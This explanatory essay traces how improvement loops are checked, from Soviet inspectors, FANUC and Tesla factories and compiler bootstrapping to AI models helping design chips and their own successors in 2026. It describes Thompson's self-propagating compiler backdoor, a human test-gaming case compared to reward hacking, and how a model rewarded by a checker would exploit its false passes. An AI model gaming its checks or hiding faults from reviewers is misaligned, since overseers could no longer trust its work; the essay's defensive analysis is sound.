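Many factories also received poor materials from suppliers that had no state inspectors, so a machine builder could do careful work and still fail inspection. The CIA judged that state acceptance had mostly made these problems worse in its first six months. Some inspectors began to reject incoming parts, as the army's agents did, and nearly half of the 727 enterprises to be added to the system were suppliers of factories already in it. If bad parts had been the main problem, adding these suppliers should have helped a lot, although they could also have sent their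 worst goods to factories outside the system.

Soviet reformers blamed poor quality on the lack of competition. One economic journalist told an audience in March 1987 that the purchaser was the best control over production and called state acceptance "the greatest retreat from restructuring to date", to applause. Gorbachev told the Central Committee that June that weak incentives and a lack of competition had created the quality problem. Popper agrees that the inspectors stood in for a customer who had no power, and doubts that they could do it well. An honest inspector will pass any machine that meets its specification, even if the specification was badly chosen, so a bad specification is a blind error.

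The events of 1987 do not distinguish between these explanations, because the inspectors arrived while suppliers and the lack of competition stayed much the same. They are good evidence that the OTKs had been passing a lot of work that broke the factories' own standards, since outsiders began rejecting it within weeks. The evidence that independent inspection improved the machines is much weaker. The CIA believed that quality had risen somewhat by 1988, but many of the early gains were in appearance, and the rejection rate fell while inspectors were under pressure to pass more.

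The inspectors were also less independent than they seemed. They no longer answered to the director, but they still worked for a government that wanted more machines that year. They could judge the work independently, but they could reject it only as long as the government would accept the lost output. A customer with another supplier can reject a bad machine and buy a good one elsewhere.

Georgiy Kolmogorov, who chaired the State Committee for Standards, accepted part of the reformers' case. In an interview he described state acceptance as a long-term measure, but later admitted that the market should eventually regulate quality in most cases. He would keep the inspectors only in industries where a monopoly left the consumer no choice, which by Popper's account still included machine building.

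## Factories where robots build robots

Soviet machine builders had inspectors in the factory and customers who could not buy elsewhere. The Japanese company FANUC is in nearly the opposite position. Its customers, in more than 100 countries, can buy from its rivals, and in some of its factories a handful of people look after machines that make parts for more machines.

FANUC makes industrial robots, a few kinds of machine tool, and the controllers and motors that drive both. Robots load the machine tools that cut parts for new robots. The International Federation of Robotics put FANUC's output at about 8,000 robots a month around the time the company built its 750,000th. Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC Europe, said in *Leading by example* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2021) that the company had more than 4,000 robots in its own plants and used what it learned from them to develop new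 products. This is an improvement loop, but FANUC's engineers make the improvements.

### A month without people

FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) dates unmanned machining at night to 1980 and 720 hours (30 days) of continuous unmanned operation to 2002. The 720 hours refer to robot cells, which are groups of machine tools that robots load and unload, not to whole factories. Popular accounts tend to overstate this record by describing FANUC's robots building one another for a month in an empty factory. Still, 720 hours is much longer than the maximum run of 72 hours that SEISANZAI Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports for another highly automated machine-tool plant.

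FANUC's largest machining factory opened near Mount Tsukuba in 2018. Robots pick rough castings out of a jumbled pile with a magnet or a vacuum hand, and driverless vehicles carry them between stages. Thirteen cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots, cut the castings. A robot finds each casting with a camera, grips it and loads it into a machine tool. Afterwards a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges, and a conveyor takes finished parts to the robot factory next door.

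Small interruptions are the main obstacle to long runs. If stops come at random and the average time between them is *T* hours, the chance of getting through 720 hours without one is

chance = e^(−720/T)

*T* has to be about 6,800 hours for a 90 percent chance. In a cell with five machine tools and five robots, each of the ten would have to average nearly eight years between stops.

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a system that responds to some failures, such as a camera not finding a casting, by repeating the step instead of stopping. Suppose a cell handles 200 castings a day and its camera misses one in 100 at random. Without retries the cell stops twice a day, but with one retry it stops about once in 50 days. Retrying doesn't help with a dirty lens, which will spoil the second picture too. It can also hide a fault that is slowly getting worse, unless someone checks how often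 the system retries.

The 720-hour runs also need a steady supply of castings. *Direct input and output system* describes the runs' material-handling system, which Tetsuro Mori of the Japanese firm Seibu Electric devised.

FANUC took years to make its automation work well. Its *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes the company's first attempt at full automation, a factory that makes metal cabinets for robot controllers. The first building opened in 2000, and its robots lost time to minor stoppages and an awkward layout. Engineers rearranged the equipment for a second building in 2011, added more automatic inspection in a third in 2016, and refitted the first in 2022. They also switched to wireless devices because cables kept causing trouble. People worked out all of these changes. The refitted building can produce 40 percent more than the third.

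### What people still do at FANUC

Automation is most complete in machining and in products made of small, standard parts. FANUC (2025) told investors that production of its controllers and motors is highly automated. It says robots do all the assembly and testing of the amplifiers that power the motors.

Larger machines take more human labour to assemble. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* shows people working alongside robots to assemble the spindles of its small machining centres and the heavy parts of its moulding machines. Finished robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection and shipping. At Tsukuba, machines bring parts to a coordinate measuring machine, but the company lists visual inspection and screw inspection among the jobs it still finds hard to automate.

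According to Tanzawa, most of the people in the factories are engineers, who get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since the engineers are left with the problems that nobody managed to automate.

FANUC's total workforce grew by 60 percent, from 6,327 to 10,113, between the financial years ending in March 2016 and March 2025, while its sales grew by 28 percent. These headcounts include sales and service staff around the world, so they don't show how many people work in the most automated plants. They do suggest that a factory with few workers can depend on many employees elsewhere in the company.

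The human share of factory work is still shrinking. According to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, machines in a motor-parts factory that the company consolidated in June 2024 now change the jaws that grip the work in a lathe and top up the cutting fluid. In October 2026 FANUC announced an AI vision product for machine shops with the slogan "Zero Setup. Zero Programming." Setup and programming are two of the jobs that machinists and part programmers still did after numerical control was introduced.

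### A test that the designers could steer

The most serious quality failure that FANUC has recently disclosed came from its design office. It involved the ROBOCUT, a machine tool that cuts metal with electric sparks from a thin wire. The sparks give off electrical noise, which can disturb other equipment, so European rules limit it. A manufacturer has to test each model under the conditions that produce the most noise. But the ROBOCUT has several thousand possible settings, and the standard doesn't specify which are the worst, so the manufacturer has to work that out.

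FANUC's *Receipt of the Special Investigation Committee Report and Our Actions Going Forward* (2024) presents the findings of two retired professors and a former president of the Tokyo High Court, whom the company asked to investigate these tests. For more than twenty years, engineers in the ROBOCUT development division had chosen test settings without recording why, and had changed them during the test so that the machine would pass. For most models, they also seem to have fitted the test machine with noise-reducing parts that customers' machines lacked. They improved the test results without making the product quieter, which AI researchers would call reward hacking if a model did it.

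Outside checks failed repeatedly. The testing laboratory and the body that issued certificates didn't know the machine well enough to ask the right questions. When a German regulator arranged its own test in 2012, managers arranged for head office to send modified parts and passed on the settings that would let the machine pass. In December 2022 internal auditors noticed that production machines lacked some of the noise-reducing parts. The division retested the machine without them, altered the settings again, and reported a pass. Auditors first questioned the test conditions in March 2024. In proper tests, some machines exceeded the limits.

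The investigators blamed pressure to cut costs and meet launch dates, among other things. The test came at the end of development, when failing it could mean redesigning the machine. Customers had not complained about the noise, and a European specialist later judged the overall risk to be low, so buyers were unlikely to catch the fault.

Better factory inspection wouldn't have caught it either. For at least one model, the production drawings left out some of the parts fitted to the test machine, so a machine could match its drawings and still differ from the one that passed the test. In April 2025 FANUC set up a quality division separate from development and production. It also promised that people from outside the development departments would attend certification tests. They will need to know enough about the machine to challenge its designers' choice of settings.

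### General Motors and Tesla

General Motors and FANUC jointly owned an American robot company from 1982 until FANUC took full ownership in 1992. GM spent heavily on robots for its car plants in the 1980s and struggled to make them work together. The best-known stories about those plants don't establish how much output GM lost, or whether the robots, the new car models or hurried launches caused the loss.

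Tesla's trouble with the Model 3, its first mass-market car, is easier to judge because the company had to explain it to shareholders while it was happening. At the beginning of 2018, Tesla aimed to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of June (Tesla, 2018). By early May it was making about 2,200 a week (The Verge, 2018), below its interim target of 2,500.

In its first-quarter letter, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly" in parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials around the factory, and two steps of final assembly. Tesla replaced the automation there with manual or semi-automated work, which it described as temporary.

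Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave shareholders a simpler explanation: Tesla had tried to automate "things that are super easy for a person to do" but very hard for a robot (Fortune, 2018). One such task was placing and gluing fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. Musk called the mats "basically fluff", according to Entrepreneur. A person can pick up and straighten a floppy mat without thinking, but a robot has to locate something that changes shape whenever it is touched.

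Tesla also added a second final-assembly line modelled on the one for its older cars. Tesla (2018) reported that cars from this line were similar in cost and quality to those from the automated line. Other parts of the factory stayed highly automated, so Tesla retreated only partly from automation. In the third quarter of 2018, the company averaged about 4,300 Model 3s a week and made a profit of $312 million (Tesla, 2018).

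The letters are good evidence of which steps failed and how far output fell short, but they don't isolate what excessive automation cost. Tesla's loss of nearly $785 million in the first quarter of 2018 covers the whole company, which was also spending on other things. The return to profit also had several causes, including much higher car sales.

Tesla brought people back mostly to do manual work. The most important human judgement was the managers' decision to abandon part of the design. Their evidence was hard to dispute, because the factory was producing too few finished cars, however well each robot performed in its own tests.

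Toyota had made a similar mistake in the late 1970s. CleanTechnica's *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated* (2018) reports an account by Jeffrey Liker, author of *The Toyota Way*, of how the company suffered from investing too much in automation too quickly. But Toyota also had a much older way of dividing work between machines and people.

### Jidoka

Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded Toyota, developed power looms in Japan from the 1890s. If a loom keeps running after a thread breaks, it weaves flawed cloth until someone notices. Toyoda fitted a device that stopped the loom when a thread broke, and a weaver then found and repaired the break. Toyota calls this principle jidoka. The word sounds the same as the ordinary Japanese word for automation, but Toyota writes it with a character that includes the sign for a person.

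Jidoka frees people from watching machines for faults. Suppose a thread breaks once an hour on each loom and takes two minutes to mend. A weaver who doesn't have to look for breaks can mend 30 an hour, and so look after up to 30 looms. If better thread makes breaks ten times rarer, the same weaver could look after 300 looms, still mending 30 breaks an hour. This partly answers Bainbridge's worry about fading skill, because someone who covers many reliable machines still gets regular practice. It doesn't help with faults so rare that even 300 looms seldom produce one.

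Toyota applied the same idea to car assembly. Workers who notice a problem pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't solve it in time. Here people also detect the faults, since many faults in a half-built car are harder for a machine to sense than a broken thread.

| Job | Toyoda's loom | FANUC's machining cells |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | A device senses the broken thread | Cameras and sensors report a failed step |
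| Stopping | The loom stops at once | The cell retries some failed steps first |
| Finding the cause | The weaver | An engineer, after an alarm |
| Changing the design | The loom's designer | FANUC's engineers |

The first two jobs are easy to automate once a designer knows what to look for. A broken thread is easy to detect, but the device won't stop a loom that is weaving the wrong pattern with sound thread. The last two jobs are harder because the same symptom can have many causes. A thread may break because it is weak, the loom pulls too hard, or the air in the mill is too dry. Mending the thread gets the loom running again in every case, but someone has to find out why it broke to prevent the next break.

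Stopping also puts pressure on people to find the cause, because every minute of downtime reduces output. FANUC's retries remove some of that pressure. Retrying makes sense for harmless random misses, provided that engineers study the record of retries even when there are no alarms.

### Machine shops that copy themselves

Some engineers would like to remove people from the process altogether. One recent proposal is for a metal box, a metre on each side, containing robot arms and miniature machine tools controlled by an AI model. Its owner would supply 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the box would use them to build a copy of itself.

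The designer starts from an estimate that a machinist would need about a year to build another machine shop. Tools a fifth of the normal size have a fifth as far to move, and a robot that never rests gets through four times as much work, but its clumsiness doubles the time:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year

The box would take about five weeks to copy itself. If every copy did the same, one box would become about a thousand in a year and more than a billion in three. These are rough calculations, not results from a working machine.

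A practitioner replied with an account of a company that had been trying to automate its machining fully for more than a decade. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to do a surprising amount:

- Once or twice a shift, an operator replaced worn cutting edges with a screwdriver, then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to size.
- Some metals came off in long strings that somebody had to untangle every 15 minutes.
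- Chips lodged under a part and tilted it, so operators cleaned the fixtures from time to time and hoped for the best.
- Software sometimes lost the measurements for a whole run, and workers had to measure 100 parts again.

Dirt caused a subtler problem with the automatic feedback. If a speck makes a good part measure 0.05 millimetres too large, the machine compensates by cutting the next one 0.05 millimetres too small. The driverless vehicles that were supposed to link the cells sat idle for over ten years.

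This is one person's recollection of one company, and it doesn't cover newer AI systems that might now do some of these jobs. It is believable partly because FANUC's engineers also struggled with cables and minor stoppages. The practitioner also said the cells were more productive than manual work and made the company a lot of money. A firm can profit from automation that needs help every few hours, but machines whose number doubles every five weeks can't keep needing help that often.

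The designer answers that people would solve each new problem once and then pass the solution to every box. But for total human help to stay constant, the help each box needs must halve every five weeks. The designer hopes this will happen but admits having no proof.

Another critic asked how much precision each generation would lose. The designer replied that the boxes could use the methods mechanics had developed by 1840. The AI would then have to supply the workman's judgement when scraping plates or correcting screws.

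The hardest objection to answer is that the box could not make some of its parts. The designer expects the box's supplies to be, by weight, 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else. The last 2 percent includes computer chips, camera sensors, copper wire and grinding wheels. Making chips requires a different industry, and even the dies for drawing wire are very hard to make on a lathe or milling machine. Each missing process needs equipment and materials that require further processes.

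The designer would simplify where possible, for example by replacing carbide cutting tools with hardened steel ones, which the box could resharpen. Critics answered that such steel also needs uncommon metals, and that manufacturers use carbide because it is cheaper overall. A simpler shop may be easier to copy but less able to make other products.

Even a tiny share of imported parts can limit how fast the boxes multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that outside factories can supply 10,000 kits of these parts every five weeks. The boxes can double for 14 generations, to about 16,000, but after that they can add only 10,000 per generation. After three years there would be about 186,000 of them instead of more than a billion. Faster growth would depend on the people and factories that make the chips increasing their output.

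## Compilers and chip-design software that build their own successors

A computer can copy a program exactly, without the errors that worn cutters and dirty castings cause in machine tools, so a software improvement loop can run for decades without drift. Exact copying can also carry a single fault through every generation. Compilers have been used to build their own successors since long before AI models began writing code.

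A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers read and write, into an executable, the version a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, such as a C compiler in C. To make a new version, they edit the compiler's source code and translate it with the old version's executable.

Compiler developers often compile a new version's source code twice. Suppose the new version includes a method for making programs run faster. The old compiler translates the new source into a compiler that produces faster programs but is itself no faster than before. When that compiler translates its own source, the result is a faster compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives this as a good reason for suppliers to release compilers that have compiled themselves.

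### A fault with no trace in the source

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He begins with a harmless case. He imagines adding the symbol `\v` to C to stand for the vertical tab character, which has the code number 11. The old compiler would reject source code that used `\v`, so the programmer first writes 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The new executable can translate `\v`, so the programmer then replaces the 11 with `\v`. From then on the source defines `\v` as `\v`, and only the executable contains the number, which it copies into each new version it compiles.

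If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, every later compiler would inherit the 12, and nobody reading the source would find anything wrong. An uneven lead screw passes on its faults in much the same way, but cutting a new screw also adds new errors.

Thompson then described altering the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a secret password to the executable. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling this once, he could restore the original source, and the corrupted executable would still insert both alterations into every new version, "with no trace in source anywhere".

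This is a blind error for people who review source code. It isn't in the text they read, so even three hundred reviewers would miss it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Nobody can follow that advice literally, because they would also have to write the operating system and design the chip.

Thompson tried the corrupted compiler on another group at Bell Laboratories. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected it, but *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) gives a fuller history. Russ Cox, a programmer who had worked on the Go language, asked Thompson for the code and found only 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. The other group had noticed that their compiler grew by a byte each time it compiled itself, because of an accidental bug in the copying. If it had copied itself perfectly, it would have stayed the same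 size, and they would not have had this sign of a fault. They eventually broke the chain of copying and ended up with a clean compiler, although Thompson recalled that they never found out what had been wrong.

The surviving version of the code doesn't have that bug. When Cox ran it, the clean compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one 12,918, so anyone who had kept a clean copy could have seen the difference. But the corrupted compiler soon produced exact copies of itself. A common test is to have a compiler translate its own source repeatedly and check that the last two results match. This catches many accidental errors, but as Wheeler explains, a corrupted compiler can pass because both results contain the same fault.

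### Checking with a second compiler

Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer had posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler worked out its assumptions, proved that it works when they hold, and demonstrated it. In the simplest case, the suspect executable, A, is supposed to have been made by compiling its own source code. The check needs a second compiler, T, from a different origin:

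1. Use T to compile A's source code. Call the result B.
2. Use B to compile the same source code. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B will look different because different compilers translated them, but they should do the same job because they come from the same source code. Wheeler compares them to two translations of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. The executables differ, but both print 4. A compiler's output is another executable, so A and B should produce identical executables when they translate the same source. If A is clean, C will match it exactly.

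If A contains the fault Thompson described, B does not, because B was made without A. C then lacks the fault too, so it will not match A.

| Check | Clean compiler | Compiler with Thompson's fault |
|---|---|---|
| People read the source code | Passes | Passes |
| The compiler translates itself and people compare the results | Passes | Passes |
| Diverse double-compiling | Passes | Fails |

Some earlier proposals also used a second compiler, but left people to judge whether two different executables would behave the same way. No general method can determine this for every pair of programs, whereas checking whether two files are identical is trivial.

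The method depends on several assumptions. T must translate every part of the source code with its intended meaning, including any non-standard features. The compiler must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files must not contain anything that would change this particular result. T can otherwise be slow, full of bugs or even malicious.

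Determinism is harder to achieve than it sounds. In Cox's experiment, two executables differed only because the compiler had written the source file's name into each. Wheeler therefore recommends first trying to recreate A by the process that supposedly made it. He found that this often fails because organisations have not recorded everything that went into the original. When it fails, a mismatch in the full check would be weak evidence of sabotage.

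Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, two small Lisp compilers (one deliberately corrupted), and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. Many attempts on GCC failed before he and a colleague worked out why, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. If the source contains a secret password, A will contain it too. People still have to read the source, but they know it accurately describes the program.

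Cox points out that nobody needs to know in advance which of the two compilers is suspect. If the results match, either both compilers are clean or both have the same fault. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a particular fault. If the compilers are independent, the chance that both have it is 1 in a million, but if T descends from A, it may be as high as 1 in 1,000. The mechanics who tested plates for flatness in threes had the same problem when all three were saddle-shaped.

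### Building up from 357 bytes

The method depends on finding a suitable T. Jeremiah Orians objected, in a mailing-list exchange about Cox's article, that it works only with a trusted compiler, or with two compilers that don't share a fault. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that his dissertation explains how to obtain either. Its suggestions include choosing a compiler by different programmers, from a different period or for a different kind of computer.

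The Go programming language avoids the problem in another way. Its compiler is written in Go, but an earlier release always builds the next one, so no version has to compile itself. The chain starts from Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C, and anyone can repeat it and compare the results. Cox says this leaves no place in the cycle for a hidden fault. That is true of the Go compilers, but somebody still has to compile Go 1.4 with a C compiler and trust that compiler.

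Programmers who work on "bootstrappable builds" try to answer it by starting from a program small enough for a person to inspect. Nieuwenhuizen (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, was puzzled that Cox had left this work out. The best-known example is Guix, a system for building and distributing free software. Since 2023 it has been able to start from a 357-byte seed program, and a patient programmer can check each of the program's 714 hexadecimal digits against the chip's manual.

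The seed does little more than turn typed digits into bytes. Programmers use it to build a slightly more capable translator, use that to build a simple C compiler, and continue until they can build GCC. People can read the source code at every step. But Guix still needs a ready-made interpreter to direct the process and an operating-system kernel to run it on, both far larger than the 357-byte seed.

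The two methods work well together because T can be a compiler grown from a seed. Wheeler likewise told Orians that there was no need to demand just one approach.

Few people use either method. Cox writes that almost nobody checks whether the executables they download match the published source, and that attackers have much easier options than Thompson's attack. The evidence for this kind of fault therefore comes from a successful demonstration rather than a history of attacks. The demonstration shows that careful review of what goes into a loop can miss a fault in the tool that carries out the work.

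### The Pentium's missing table entries

All these checks run on chips, and Thompson warned that a well-hidden fault in microcode, a processor's lowest level of instructions, would be "almost impossible to detect". Engineers design chips with software that runs on earlier chips, so chip design is an improvement loop too. They describe a circuit in a language similar to a programming language, and software turns the description into logic gates, places them and routes the wires between them.

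Other software checks the design before engineers send it to be manufactured. A simulator runs it on test inputs, while an equivalence checker tries to prove that two versions of a circuit always behave the same way. A programmer can correct a mistake in a compiler in minutes, but correcting one in a finished chip can take months and require new masks, the stencils that factories use to print circuits.

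The best-known failure of these checks is in Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993. It divided by a faster method than its predecessor used, looking up each digit of the answer in a table built into the chip. Five entries that should have been 2 were missing, and the chip read them as 0. Intel said a script had left them out when engineers transferred the table to the hardware. As a result, the chip gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

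Most divisions never reached the missing entries. Intel estimated that about one random division in 9 billion would go wrong, so the chance of finding the flaw with *N* random tests was

chance = 1 − e^(−N / 9 billion)

A billion random tests would have had about a 10 percent chance of finding the error, and raising that to 90 percent would have taken about 21 billion. Comparing the finished table with the intended one, entry by entry, would have taken little more than a thousand comparisons, but it required someone to suspect that the table might have changed on its way into the chip.

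Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the flaw by accident while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. In June 1994, soon after he added a Pentium to his group of computers, he noticed that some results disagreed. By October he had ruled out his own program and other parts of the machine. Intel's testers had also found the flaw by then, and the company had planned to correct it in later chips without announcing it.

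Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. It said a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the Pentium, calculated that some users might encounter it every 24 days and stopped shipping those machines. IBM was developing a competing processor, so it was not a neutral judge, but unlike Soviet factories, it could refuse a supplier's flawed product. In December Intel offered to replace any flawed Pentium and set aside $475 million to do so.

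Chip makers have since relied much more on mathematical proof to check their designs. Checking takes up around half of the time spent on a typical project. Yet in a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells chip-design software, only 14 percent of projects got a chip right at the first attempt, down from 24 percent two years earlier. Larger and more specialised designs may explain much of the fall. The failures also include mistakes that engineers caught in the first physical chips, before any reached customers.

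### AI models that improve chips

AI models now take part in this loop. At Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, they help design and verify circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, hopes one day to ask a model for a new graphics chip and leave it to work alone for a couple of days. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, developed with Broadcom. OpenAI's own models sped up the project, which took nine months from design to production. Jalapeño runs language models, so those models helped design hardware for their successors.

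On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes its work on Jalapeño and a collaboration with AMD. According to Webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's models improved the performance, power use and area of AMD's flagship graphics-chip design by up to 14 percent. AMD's engineers had already optimised the design heavily. OpenAI described the result as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture and has saved others for future versions.

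The models rewrote the code that describes the circuits. They used tools from Synopsys, a chip-design software company, to check that each change preserved the original behaviour and to estimate its effect on speed, power and area. AMD itself verified smaller gains, of less than 10 percent, in parts of its next main processor. For the graphics chip, Webindia123 names the Synopsys tools but no person or team that signed off the changes before manufacture. AMD, which did not develop the models, still controlled what went into its own design and could reject the models' changes.

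Checking that behaviour has not changed works well for this kind of optimisation, because the old circuit serves as the reference. But the check cannot catch mistakes in the old circuit. If the Pentium's five entries had already been missing from the original, an equivalence checker would have rejected any version that restored them. The check also can't be used in the same way when a model designs a chip from scratch. A new design has to be checked against the specification, and somebody has to make sure that the specification is right. OpenAI tested design from scratch as well as optimisation, using two small open-source processors. Over 9,881 scored runs, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average results on both processors, whether it was improving an existing design or writing a new one from a specification.

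The number of attempts also affects how many faulty changes get through. Suppose a checking tool wrongly passes one faulty change in 100,000. Engineers who submit 500 faulty changes during a project have about a 0.5 percent chance of getting one through. A model that submits 200,000 faulty changes to the same tool should get about two through.

Training could add to this problem. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reported in October that the two companies were building a model to operate chip-design tools. Expert use of those tools should help a model find its own mistakes. But a model rewarded for any circuit the tools accept will also favour circuits they accept wrongly. Chip makers could reduce this risk by applying Wheeler's principle: running another company's checker on the same changes, provided the model wasn't trained against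 that checker too.

Testing the finished chip provides a further check that doesn't depend on the design software's description of it. Changes that OpenAI's models proposed for Jalapeño cut the area of the logic by about 13 percent in one of its main computing units and 10 percent in another, and OpenAI validated these improvements during its first tests of the physical chips. Such tests still cover only the cases that somebody runs, and the Pentium had been on sale for over a year before Nicely's calculations revealed its division error.

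## AI laboratories in 2026: which steps people still check

AMD could reject the changes that OpenAI's models made to its chip designs. An AI company that uses its own models to develop their successors has no such separate buyer, because it trains the models, uses them and judges their work. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published findings on how much of this development work people still do.

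The research group Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six phases. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), uses these phases to sort the work that researchers give to coding agents, models that write and run code by themselves over many steps. The table combines what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed. The evidence is thinnest for the last two rows.

| Phase | Who does the work | Who checks it |
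|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on and where to put resources | People | People, who also choose whether to scale up, pause or release a model |
| Design ideas and specifications | Mostly people, with suggestions from agents | Researchers choose which ideas to pursue |
| Build code and datasets | Agents write most of the code | Automated reviewers and engineers |
| Run training and tests | People and agents, which increasingly watch the runs | Monitoring software, and researchers who step in |
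| Analyze results | People and agents | Researchers judge which results to trust |
| Communicate findings and decisions | People and agents | Mainly the colleagues who read them |

In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly for research and infrastructure code. By August they used them more in every phase, especially for technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, though, because a one-line decision to cancel a project can matter more than ten thousand lines of code.

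The design phase may already be changing. In interviews for a second OpenAI report in November, researchers were asked about ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and said people had come up with them. They said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

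### Who reviews the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic calculated the share from the lines it could trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining code came from other software. The share doesn't measure how closely engineers directed the work, since an engineer may have specified a change in detail or given Claude a one-sentence goal.

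The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds to human checking.

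That result doesn't include false alarms, which matter because engineers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many. The reviewer may also do worse on today's code, because Claude now writes most of it and a reviewer from the same family of models may share the writer's misunderstandings, much as three metal plates ground against one another can all end up with the same saddle-shaped error.

Catching a third of the bugs also doesn't offset an eightfold increase in code. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, which suggests a similar number of bugs per line. At that rate, a team that merges eight times as much code would have more than five times as many bugs left after the reviewer removes a third of them (8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3). To keep the total where it was, bugs per line would have to fall by about 80 percent.

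Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. The success rate can rise because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because the user notices fewer of them.

Some employees' comments suggest that they are losing touch with the work. One had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge expected people who only supervise a process to lose their feel for it in this way, although a few comments can't show how common this is.

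At OpenAI, several research-support teams held office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers get help sooner, but they have fewer chances to learn from one another how the systems fail.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested whether its models can choose what to try next in an investigation. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, all from real sessions between January and March 2026. The researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing.

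Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64 percent.

Models can more easily beat researchers at moments chosen because the researcher went astray, so Anthropic ran the test on another 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time, which suggests that the judge did not simply prefer suggestions from other models. But the judge had information about the outcome of the researcher's choice and had to estimate the outcome of the model's.

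How often the model would do better over a whole session depends on how often researchers go astray. If *q* is the share of moments at which they do, and their choices are strong the rest of the time,

model better = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If researchers choose badly at a fifth of decision points, the model makes the better choice about 29 percent of the time. That share would reach 50 percent only if researchers chose badly at more than two thirds of them. Real sessions also contain many middling choices, which neither set covers.

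The model may be more useful for second opinions. A researcher who always followed its advice would correct many bad decisions but also abandon many good ones, so someone still has to judge which suggestions to accept. The test did not measure how well people or models can do this.

Models do much better when somebody has already set the goal and the test. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

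### How much the agents finish

In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, including that of agents started by other agents. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio doesn't mean that the agents did three days' worth of a researcher's work. Time an agent spends on a hopeless approach also counts. The Rundown AI reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

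For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system classify tasks by how long a person would have needed and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half had needed at least one human intervention.

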